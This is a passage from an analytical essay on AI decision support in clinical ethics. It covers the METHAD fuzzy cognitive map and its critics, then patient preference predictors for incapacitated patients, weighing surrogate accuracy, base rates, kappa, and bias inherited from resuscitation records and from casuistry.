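The user enters up to twenty answers. The first questions cover the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life may matter much more to some patients than to others. Under beneficence, the user estimates how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely each gain is. A slider records whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. Under non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses, how likely they are, and how willing the patient is to risk them.

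The questions about autonomy follow the usual order of consultation for patients who have lost capacity. The user rates capacity on four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". The user also rates how well any advance directive fits the present decision and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the recommendation should depend on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

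Graded answers fix some faults of the five yes/no factors. For the woman with a DNR order who choked on her lunch, a user could enter a small but real chance that CPR would save her and rate her order as a poor fit for choking. But the coroner in Kathleen Gregory's case and the medical centre would have rated the fit of her plan differently, and the program cannot determine which rating was right. There is still no separate input for a tattoo, so the user would have to decide whether it counts as a directive, which is the question the Miami doctors took to their ethicists.

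### How the map calculates

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others for the principles. A positive connection means that more of one thing produces more of another, as when more capacity produces more autonomy, and a negative connection means that more of one produces less of the other. The map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some of the twenty answers must share a node, since the principles and the final recommendation need nodes too.

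At each step, every node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed it by the weights of the connections and adds up the products. An S-shaped function then converts the sum *x* to a value between 0 and 1. A common choice is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The example below updates the autonomy node for an adult with limited capacity and a directive that half fits her situation. Capacity and age are inputs to this node in METHAD, but the third input and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

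| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional capacity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Fit of the directive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Sum | | | 0.94 |

The node's new value is f(0.94), or about 0.72. If the same woman had full capacity, the sum would be 1.50 and the value about 0.82. The curve flattens towards the top, so a large difference in capacity produces a small difference in autonomy. The other weights would have to amplify that small difference for her refusal to outweigh a large medical benefit.

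All the nodes pass their values along their connections at the same time. The autonomy node, for instance, passes its value to a node for following the patient's preference. The calculation repeats until the values stop changing, and the output node's value is then the recommendation.

Meier and colleagues publish graphs of this process. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, the output first rises sharply because the treatment would help so much, then falls until the program advises against it. The refusal was among the answers from the start, even though the curve looks like someone having second thoughts. The initial rise probably happens only because the benefit had fewer connections to cross before it reached the output.

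### Breeding a set of weights

The ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to include and which to connect. To find the weights, the programmers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution:

1. Generate a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the map.
2. Run every guess on the training cases and compare its outputs with the agreed answers.
3. Keep the guesses that come closest and breed new ones from them. If one parent has weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 on three connections and the other has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, a child might get 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5.
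4. Change a few weights at random from time to time, so that the pool doesn't become too uniform.
5. Stop when the results are good enough, or when many generations have passed without improvement.

Meier and colleagues present the map as a compromise between deep neural networks and logical rules. A deep neural network needs far more examples, and its internal nodes are hard to interpret. Logical rules like those MedEthEx learned are easy to read, but the team thought they handled matters of degree poorly and would grow into a long, convoluted list. Every node in the map has a name, and an ethicist can check whether a learned weight is plausible.

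That check is less informative than it sounds, because a genetic algorithm starts from random guesses, and with so few cases, two runs could fit the answers about equally well using different weights. An ethicist might then find that autonomy counts strongly in one version and less in the other, and be unable to use the training cases to decide between them.

### Who supplied the answers

The team trained METHAD on cases of the kind that come before clinical ethics committees. To reduce local influence, they took the cases from seven published collections rather than from their own hospital. Carson Strong, whose procedure inspired Truth-Teller, co-wrote one of the collections. The team rejected court judgments because what is legal isn't always ethical, and public surveys because respondents couldn't absorb the detail of a real case.

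The book often suggested a preferred solution. Where it didn't, the institute's ethics team entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach, so some of the "agreed" answers are one group's predictions about what other ethicists would say. The team also added variants of the cases, each with one value changed, to show the program which factors mattered.

The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the 69 cases, about 46, and tested it on the remaining 23. They repeated this with three different splits, training ten models on each because the search is partly random. The output differed from the agreed answer by an average of 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on the unseen cases. When outputs of 0.5 or more were counted as approval, the program's answer matched the ethicists' in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen ones, or about 17 out of 23.

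| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

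The gap between training and test results isn't surprising, since 46 original cases had to determine 54 weights. The variants help, but they aren't new dilemmas. Whether 75% is good depends partly on the mix of answers, and the article reports no baseline. If ethicists favoured treatment in two thirds of the cases, a program that always recommended it would score 67%. Nobody should expect METHAD to reach 100%, though, because ethicists sometimes disagree with one another. In the GenEth study, the four outside ethicists matched the approved answers only about 85% of the time.

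### Refusals and requests

At first METHAD failed on cases where competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion. Its outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, in favour of treating patients against their will. Patients usually want treatment that offers a large benefit at little risk, and most such training cases had ended in treatment, so few showed autonomy prevailing over benefit. The team added more variants in which autonomy prevailed, and the program improved. The 92% for refusals was presumably measured after this change.

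MedEthEx had answered this same question with a logical clause, and Meier and colleagues describe it as less controversial than most, since the law protects a competent patient's refusal. A single rule applied before the map would have settled it. The repair also worked only because everyone knew the right answer and could see that the program's answer was wrong. An error of the same size in a disputed case might go unnoticed.

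The program may make the opposite error with requests for futile treatment. A competent patient can refuse a treatment but can't oblige a doctor to provide a useless one. If a program gives a patient's wishes enough weight for a refusal to override a large benefit, it may give too much weight to a request. That could be one reason for the low score of 60% in this group, though nine cases are too few to tell.

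In one of the team's three published examples, a patient with limited capacity asks for an intervention that is unlikely to prolong her life and would probably make it worse. Under beneficence, the user enters little or no gain in life expectancy. Under non-maleficence, the user enters a loss of quality of life and a high likelihood that it will occur. Nobody can establish how much risk she is willing to take, so the user leaves that answer open. Under autonomy, the user picks one of the two middle levels of capacity and records that she wants the treatment. The output at first reflects her wishes, then falls as the futility of the treatment takes effect, and the program recommends against the treatment.

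That is probably right, but a casuist would first want to know why she is asking. If she thinks the treatment will cure her, someone should explain that it won't. If her first grandchild is due in three weeks, even a slim chance of living that long may be worth a great deal to her. The slider and the question about risk come close to capturing these reasons, but a user can answer them only after someone has talked with her.

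### The missing principle

METHAD leaves out justice, the fourth principle. Meier and colleagues explain that theories of fair distribution conflict, and health systems apply different ones. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the greatest benefit from its budget, while American health care leaves more to individuals. Any formula would have built one country's politics into the program, so METHAD leaves questions of cost and scarcity to the user.

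*Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a serious fault. According to the commentary, designers can't set justice aside even in a pilot, because social and economic conditions can't be separated from the other factors. For example, a patient's expected gain from a treatment may be small because he could never afford earlier care. As a model, the commentary offers a system that helps committees decide who may use genomic data. Every applicant fills in the same form, and the system compares the proposed use with the terms the donors consented to.

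The objection is stronger than the case for using the data system as a model. That system works because donors' consent forms already state the terms, but nobody has written down comparable terms for who gets the last intensive care bed. Meier and colleagues are right that distribution matters little in most bedside decisions about resuscitation, but it does matter when two patients need the same ventilator, because METHAD would assess each patient separately and might recommend it for both.

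### Is agreement with ethicists the right test?

*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) compares METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training includes early scans in which radiologists missed a tumour that later tests found. METHAD learns only from ethicists' verdicts, so at best it can equal the ethicists.

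Meier and colleagues said they aimed only to reproduce what ethics committees typically recommend. A system that did this well would be useful at night in a hospital without a committee. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues agree, and suggest that pooling the verdicts of many committees might do better than relying on any one of them. Pooling would reduce the effect of any one committee's quirks, but it would preserve any mistake that most committees share.

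Their second, more damaging objection is that METHAD is trained mostly on cases that committees can settle, while committees need help with the cases they can't. They cite Charlie Gard, a British baby whose treatment would have meant three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. Nobody knows whether the trade-offs that are right in easier cases are right in his. A casuist also becomes less certain as cases get further from the paradigm, but she can see how far away she is, whereas METHAD produces a number regardless of the distance.

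Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose training a program on ordinary people's judgments about a very large number of simple cases, to capture how moral judgment responds to factors such as harms and intentions. That would provide far more data, but it wouldn't remove their own worry, because simple cases are even less like Charlie Gard's than the textbook ones are.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suspect a bias towards intervening because the scale has no neutral midpoint and an output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. This is unlikely to affect many patients, although a band of "undecided" outputs around 0.5 would be sensible. Their stronger argument is that beneficence and non-maleficence both score the outcomes of treatment, so outcomes are counted twice, and duties and fairness get too little weight. One would expect such a program to fail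 on refusals by competent patients, as METHAD did early on.

### A number in place of deliberation

Meier and colleagues consider a graded output useful because it identifies borderline cases that need closer scrutiny. An output of 0.52 does suggest that someone should look again, but it could arise because strong reasons conflict or because the patient is unlike anyone in the training set. Such an unusual patient could just as easily get 0.9, which would not mark the case as borderline.

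Doctors also owe patients reasons. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think a program like METHAD could help provide them even when a committee rejects its advice. People often can't say how much each consideration influenced their judgment. If the program gives beneficence a certain weight and the committee thinks it deserves more, the committee has to explain why, and can pass that explanation on to the patient. This is the best use suggested for the program, and it doesn't require the program to be right. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that people may anchor on the first piece of evidence they receive, so a committee would do better to reach its own view before it sees the program's advice.

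Other commentators doubt that the number is worth having. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou call METHAD a case of "technical sweetness", a tool built because it could be, without enough thought about its purpose. Tod Chambers considers the opposite view, that a patient with mysterious symptoms doesn't care what kind of intelligence finds the cause. The comparison with diagnosis is weak because a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis even if nobody understands how it was reached, whereas only reasons can support a moral recommendation.

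In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 44 papers and collected the reasons for and against. Most of the reasons concern autonomy, because most of the proposed tools would predict what an incapacitated patient wants. Supporters also hope that software could bring ethics support to small hospitals and ease the burden on relatives who have to decide. Critics fear that relatives would suffer more when the program disagreed with them, that clinicians who no longer work through hard cases would lose the ability to do so, and that a hospital might adjust a program to suit its budget.

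Almost all of this is conjecture, because only one of the 44 papers reported empirical research, and METHAD was the only one of the five tools they discussed that had been built. Benzinger and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of human ethics consultation, so they can't say whether any such tool improves on it. The team in Munich had no established alternative to measuring agreement with ethicists, though that may be a poor test.

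### The project since 2022

Meier and colleagues answered their critics later in 2022 in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*. Its abstract, on PhilArchive, separates complaints about how they developed METHAD from the larger question of whether hospitals should use such systems. Meier and Hein's 2023 conference talk, *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, described the same design and suggested using it to train students or give families informal guidance. The article had called for hundreds of new training cases, but the project's website, *METHAD*, still reports 69.

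Lukas Meier returned to METHAD in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026), comparing it with an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot, like METHAD, made a mistake about a patient's right to refuse treatment. It explained its reasons but avoided a definite recommendation, while METHAD gives one without explaining it in words. Meier would like a tool that does both. He considers 75% agreement too low for clinical use and would leave real decisions to people for now.

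## Patients who left no directive

Suppose a seventy-eight-year-old woman is in hospital after a severe stroke. She can't speak or follow what people say. She has no DNR order and never wrote an advance directive. Most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. Her doctors have to decide whether to attempt CPR if her heart stops. Following the usual order of consultation, they ask her son what she would have chosen.

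If a patient left no directive, her surrogate may not know what she would have wanted. A program might help by looking at past cases, but it would need records of what people like her wanted, or of what she herself wanted earlier. MedEthEx and METHAD learned instead from ethicists' judgments about what was right.

### How often surrogates guess right

Nobody can ask the woman whether her son's answer is correct. Researchers therefore describe hypothetical emergencies to competent people, record their choices, and separately ask a surrogate to predict those choices. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

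Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of surrogates' predictions and gives a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged fifty and over who lived with a partner. (This is Clément Meier, not the Lukas Meier who worked on METHAD.) When asked whether their partner would want CPR, 27.3% gave the wrong answer, and some others said they had no idea. Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about treatment rather well or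 very well. Their confidence had some basis, since people who felt they knew "very well" got about half a question more right, out of three about treatment, than people who admitted they didn't know.

Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which surrogates' values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for patients with dementia.

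*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a harsher claim, that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems inconsistent with a figure of 68%, since tossing a coin would give 50%. But there is another way to define chance. If nearly everyone wants a treatment, a surrogate can be right nearly every time without knowing anything about the patient. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

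κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the surrogates had given the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no higher than pₑ.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* used kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, in a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs and four hypothetical stroke scenarios. In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves clots, and the surrogates also predicted "yes" 195 times. The surrogates were right for 192 patients, or 96%. The agreement expected by chance was 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so kappa was only 0.18. Of the five patients who didn't want the drug, the surrogates identified one. A person who knew none of the patients and always answered "yes" would have been right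 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18.

So a surrogate's accuracy, like METHAD's, means little until one knows how well a stranger could do by giving the most common answer.

### What makes another patient similar

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that a stranger could apply, because it uses only the patient's prognosis. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no numbers, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the description of the prognosis was gloomy. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above surrogates' overall accuracy of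 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed adding that information. In 2014 they set out a formal plan for a patient preference predictor, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes. It would work in three stages:

1. Researchers survey a very large number of people. They record each person's age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, religion and place of residence, along with health, general values and relevant experiences. They also ask what treatment the person would want in various hypothetical situations.
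2. A statistical model finds which of these characteristics go with which preferences, and how strongly.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters her characteristics and her medical situation, and the model estimates the probability that she would want the treatment.

For the woman with the stroke, similar patients might be widowed, religious women in their seventies who were asked to imagine a severe stroke. The survey data would determine how much each characteristic counts. That is an improvement on the resuscitation example with five factors, in which a programmer had to invent the weights. But the weights from the survey measure how well a characteristic predicts people's answers, not how much it ought to count in a decision.

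*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's treatment choices from material by or about her. Engineers would take a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text, and train it further on material such as her emails, health records, blog posts and answers to interviews. Doctors would then ask the model what she would have chosen.

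*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a model might find. In 1990 a man called John wrote to his friend Jack, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John said he would never want to be kept alive like that. This is very close to casuistry, because John had judged a case and John's doctors can ask how his own situation resembles it. His verdict also carries more authority than a stranger's, because it was about his own life.

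Nikola Biller-Andorno, a bioethicist in Zurich, and her colleagues interviewed staff at a university hospital about how decisions on CPR were made there and whether a program could help. The staff said they knew too little about patients' wishes, had too little time, and let personal bias affect their decisions. Many were open to using a program. The researchers didn't define in advance what would make two patients similar. In a blog post about the study, Biller-Andorno imagined that the next step might produce a simple score, a pattern that only a machine could have found, or nothing useful, in which case talking to patients and relatives would remain the best method.

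### Tests on resuscitation

A Swiss team that included Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalised predictor, has since built a predictor of whether a person would want CPR. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people. The team trained one model on demographic data, a second on information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They tested each model on people whose answers weren't in its training data. All three predicted a person's wish about CPR better than the person's partner did, and the best average accuracy was 70.6%.

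Clément Meier and colleagues found that 63.3% wanted CPR in a smaller sample of couples from the Swiss part of the same survey. If the proportion was about the same among the 1,811, a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model, using all its data about people, would then have improved on that by roughly seven percentage points.

The comparison with partners also depends on how one counts partners who said they had no idea. Suppose 10% said this about CPR. With 27.3% wrong, 62.7% would be right, well below the model's accuracy. But among those who gave an answer, almost 70% would be right, about the same as the model. A relative who says "I don't know" hasn't misled the doctors and has told them something useful.

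| Question | Surrogates right | Simple rule right | The simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scenarios compared in 2007 | 78.4% | 78.5% | Treat if there is a 1% chance of an acceptable recovery |
| Clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | 96% | 97.5% | Always predict "yes" |
| CPR, Swiss couples | under 72.7% | 63.3% | Always predict "yes" |
| Life-prolonging measures with recovery unlikely, Swiss couples | 81.3% | 94.6% | Always predict "no" |

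The same people gave the answers in the last two rows. The CPR question was about what they would want in their current health, which 85% rated as good or better. The other question was about being incapacitated after an accident, stroke or heart attack, with little hope of recovery, and nearly all of them said they would then forgo measures to prolong life. The woman with the stroke is in the second situation. A model trained on answers to the first question could badly mislead her doctors, even if it predicted those answers accurately.

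Survey answers may also depend on mistaken beliefs. In another Swiss survey, 80% of respondents wanted resuscitation, but they tended to overestimate the chance of survival, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation*. A predictor trained on their answers would predict what people want when they expect CPR to work better than it does. A doctor talking to a competent patient would correct the mistake before recording the patient's decision.

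*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports one of two small tests of language models. Researchers showed GPT-4, now an old model, some of a person's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments. In a further experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Ten well-chosen questions might therefore be nearly as useful to a model as a much longer questionnaire, at least for choices of this kind.

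In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train a chatbot as their own proxy for decisions about CPR. Each person set out their preferences, then considered five situations: a treatable illness, cancer that had become incurable, being confined to bed after chemotherapy, a costly move to a nursing home, and the last weeks of life with the family in disagreement. The chatbot and the participants agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, or 65 out of 75 if everyone answered all five.

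This is much higher than 68%, but the participants had just told the chatbot what mattered to them. A son whose mother never discussed the subject doesn't have that information. The situations also ranged from one in which most people would want CPR to one in which many wouldn't, so a simple rule might have done well too. Such a proxy might most benefit people who can't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, like six of the study's 15 participants.

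Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, plans to test AI surrogates on patient data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that the project was still conceptual. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. This excludes everyone for whom CPR failed and almost everyone whose heart stopped and who didn't receive it. Survivors may also be glad to be alive and report that they had wanted CPR all along. Ahmad hopes for a model that is right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as human surrogates already are.

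### When 80% would refuse

Suppose a predictor with excellent data shows that 80% of patients like the woman with the stroke would refuse CPR. A hospital adopts the rule "follow the majority" and withholds CPR from all of them. The rule respects the wishes of most of these patients but fails everyone in the other 20%, however strongly they wanted CPR.

Surrogates make more mistakes in total but distribute them differently. If 800 of 1,000 such patients would refuse CPR and 200 would want it, and surrogates are right 75% of the time for both groups, they would be wrong about 200 of the patients who would refuse it and 50 of those who would want it.

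| | Resuscitated against their wishes | Denied CPR they wanted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Follow the surrogate | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The majority rule has fewer errors, but the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. On the first set of numbers in the Miami tattoo example, denying CPR to someone who wanted it costs twice as much on average as resuscitating someone against their wishes. If each unwanted resuscitation counts as 1, the majority rule costs 400, while following the surrogates costs 200 + 100, or 300. The less accurate method does less harm. (If unwanted resuscitation were bad enough, the result would be reversed.)

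Dividing the patients into smaller groups helps somewhat. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 belong to a religious community in which 60% want CPR. That accounts for 150 of the 200 who want it, leaving 50 among the other 750. If the hospital now attempts CPR for the religious patients and withholds it from the rest, it makes 100 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But 100 religious patients who would have refused CPR now receive it because most of their community wants it.

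A hospital could also combine the statistic with the son's answer. If he says his mother would want CPR, and he is right 75% of the time, the probability that she would refuse falls from 80% to about 57%. With the losses given above, doctors should attempt CPR whenever that probability is below about 67%, so they should do as he says. If 95% of similar patients would refuse, however, his answer lowers the probability only to about 86%, and doctors should not attempt CPR.

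That second result seems wrong if he remembers a particular conversation. The calculation treats him as an average surrogate, but a man who can report what his mother said after her sister's stroke is probably much more reliable. If he is right 95% of the time, the probability of refusal falls to 50% and the doctors should attempt CPR. The doctors therefore have to ask how he knows, which they can't learn from a survey.

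### Statistics about other people

Critics of the original predictor object that it would base a decision about this woman on facts about other people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the objection that medical decisions should depend on the patient's own values and not on broad correlations with race, age or social position.

Suppose the model predicts refusal partly because the woman is a widow. If someone had asked her before the stroke why she would refuse CPR, she might have said that she had watched her husband die on a ventilator, but she wouldn't have given widowhood itself as the reason. Widowhood may predict refusal because many widows have had similar experiences, but the prediction doesn't show whether she is one of them. In casuistry, a maxim explains why the paradigm case counts for the new one. The model has many cases and a measure of similarity, but no such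 maxim.

In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues reply to several versions of this objection. They point out that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is helpful even if nobody knows why. Medicine rarely offers certainty, and doctors use effective treatments before anyone understands how they work. A predictor should therefore be compared with existing practice, in which surrogates often guess wrong.

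This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker than it sounds as a comparison of accuracy. The evidence shows simple rules and models doing about as well as surrogates, or at best a little better. The reply also doesn't fully meet the objection, which is about the kind of evidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose 80 out of 100 spectators at a football ground climbed the fence without paying. Most people would object to fining a spectator picked at random, although there is an 80% chance he is guilty. One witness's testimony that he climbed would seem a better basis for the fine, even if such witnesses are right only 75% of the time.

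But the football ground can let him go, while doctors have no neutral choice because they must either attempt CPR or not. When nobody knows anything about a patient's wishes, hospitals attempt it, partly on the assumption that most people would want it. That assumption is also a judgment about other people, usually made without any data on patients in her condition. So the objection is convincing when a statistic would displace evidence about the woman herself, such as her son's memory of a conversation. Without such evidence, better statistics can only improve on a default that already depends on a guess about what most people want.

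The personalised predictor would avoid the objection if it used the patient's own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such a predictor is always one or the other. If John's email exists, his family and doctors can read it, so a model's prediction is largely unnecessary. A prediction seems unhelpful for a patient whose messages were all about football and recipes, since it is hard to see how they could reveal what she thought about CPR.

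The first half of the dilemma leaves out the work of finding the email. A family in a hospital corridor can't read thirty years of correspondence, so a program that found three relevant passages would be very useful. It wouldn't have to predict anything, and the family could judge for themselves whether John's remark to Jack was a settled view or an expression of sympathy. They would also have to consider how old the remark was. A systematic review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

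Starke and Jox warned that when a patient's own writing contains little relevant information, a personalised model may default to whatever view was most common in its original training data. Doctors would then unknowingly rely on statistics about other people. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better training might solve, and they want to settle the question by experiment. As of April 2026 they were still working on a detailed prototype.

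### What doctors and surrogates think

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, because these doctors often treat patients who can't decide for themselves. The researchers asked them to imagine a hospital program that uses a patient's medical record to predict her wishes when she has no valid directive. The doctors rated statements about the program and wrote down the opportunities and risks they saw.

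The doctors were sceptical of the program but didn't reject it. Their most common hope was for faster decisions (122 doctors), followed by greater objectivity (88). Their most common fear was that decisions would become less human (146), well ahead of overreliance on the program (55) and wrong predictions (46). Only three doctors saw no risks, and 21 saw no opportunities.

The doctors thought more highly of human ethics consultation. About 82% worked where it was available, though only 59% of those had ever used it. One doctor said a program couldn't replace the way staff and relatives stop, step back from the pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. Another said that patients are entitled to make irrational decisions, which a program designed to be objective might not allow for.

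These answers concern an imaginary program described without a figure for its accuracy, so they can't show whether the doctors would still hesitate over one that clearly did better than relatives. The fear that decisions would become less human might well remain, because it isn't about accuracy.

Surrogates are more welcoming of patient preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea. Their support was conditional on surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, determining how treatment decisions are made. Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

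The other five had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what she would have chosen, so they wouldn't use a predictor. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictions could improve such decisions too. This is plausible, since what is good for someone depends partly on what she cares about. But a surrogate who puts the patient's interests first may reasonably give her predicted wishes less weight than the predictor's designers intended.

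Shalowitz and colleagues had already recognized that accuracy wouldn't settle the matter, because a patient may care more about who decides for her than about what they decide. The woman with the stroke might have preferred that her son decide, even if he chose wrongly and a program would have chosen correctly. Researchers could survey people about this preference too.

### Orders that nobody discussed

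Surveys like Rid and Wendler's are expensive. Hospitals already have records of many resuscitation decisions, and training a predictor on those would be much cheaper. But a resuscitation order shows what a doctor wrote, which may not be what the patient wanted.

In spring 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, relatives and care workers in England reported that doctors were making do-not-resuscitate (DNACPR) decisions without asking the patients, and in some places for whole groups at once. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, investigated and published its findings in March 2021 as *Protect, respect, connect*. Adult social care providers reported 9,679 new DNACPR decisions since 17 March 2020, and said that 508 of these (about 5%) had not been agreed in discussion with the person or with a relative or carer. Of roughly 2,000 providers that answered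 a separate question, 119 (about 6%) felt that people in their care had been subject to blanket decisions.

Providers reported these figures themselves, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. Averaged across the country, 5% of decisions would have little effect on a trained model, but blanket decisions are concentrated in particular homes and groups. If a doctor made the same decision for everyone in a home for people with learning disabilities, having a learning disability would strongly predict a DNACPR decision in a model trained on those decisions, and the model would apply that pattern to residents of other homes.

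The usual test of a predictor wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppose 90% of the residents of some care homes have DNACPR decisions, but only 60% would refuse CPR if asked. A model trained on these records predicts "no CPR" for every resident. When its developers test it on other records from the same homes, it is right 90% of the time, although it is right about what the residents want only 60% of the time. The developers can't discover the difference without asking the residents.

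The problem also arises outside a pandemic. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model that reproduced those orders perfectly would usually have been wrong about what the patients wanted.

In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system trained on such records may reproduce or amplify the difference. The paper attributes it both to long-standing mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. Designers should respond differently to these two causes, but the records don't distinguish between them. If Black patients more often want CPR, a fair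 predictor should reflect that, because forcing equal predictions would override their wishes. If some of them would refuse CPR but don't trust the hospital enough to sign a form, copying the records would lead to treatment they don't want.

The same paper suggests that a model based on one patient's data would do much better. This is true only if the data reflect the patient's own wishes. If a doctor added a DNACPR decision to a woman's file in April 2020 without telling her, a personalised predictor trained on that file could treat the decision as evidence of what she wanted.

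### Does casuistry inherit the bias?

Two philosophers raised a similar worry about casuistry long before anyone trained a predictor. John Arras, in *Getting Down to Cases* (1991), was sympathetic to the method but thought it might be too uncritical. If a whole society is prejudiced, its settled cases will reflect that prejudice, and reasoning from them will extend it to new cases. Loretta Kopelman, in *Case Method and Casuistry* (1994), argued that bias can enter whenever a casuist describes, selects or compares cases. The casuist must already have general views about what is relevant, and some of those views will be biased. Looking at more cases won't expose the bias if the casuist interprets them using the same views.

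The blanket decisions of 2020 fit this description well. Someone who believed that disabled people have a poor quality of life would describe each resident by her disability, find the residents alike, and make the same decision for all of them. One of the German doctors feared that a predictor would do this too. The doctor wrote that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment.

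Casuists can reply that people also use cases to criticise other cases. Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* gives a long historical example. The medieval Church condemned lending money at interest, and the paradigm was a rich man exploiting a poor neighbour. As trade grew, casuists compared this with a merchant who lends to a business partner and loses the chance to use the money himself. They gradually concluded that the condemnation didn't extend to the merchant, and so changed an accepted rule without first adopting a new moral theory.

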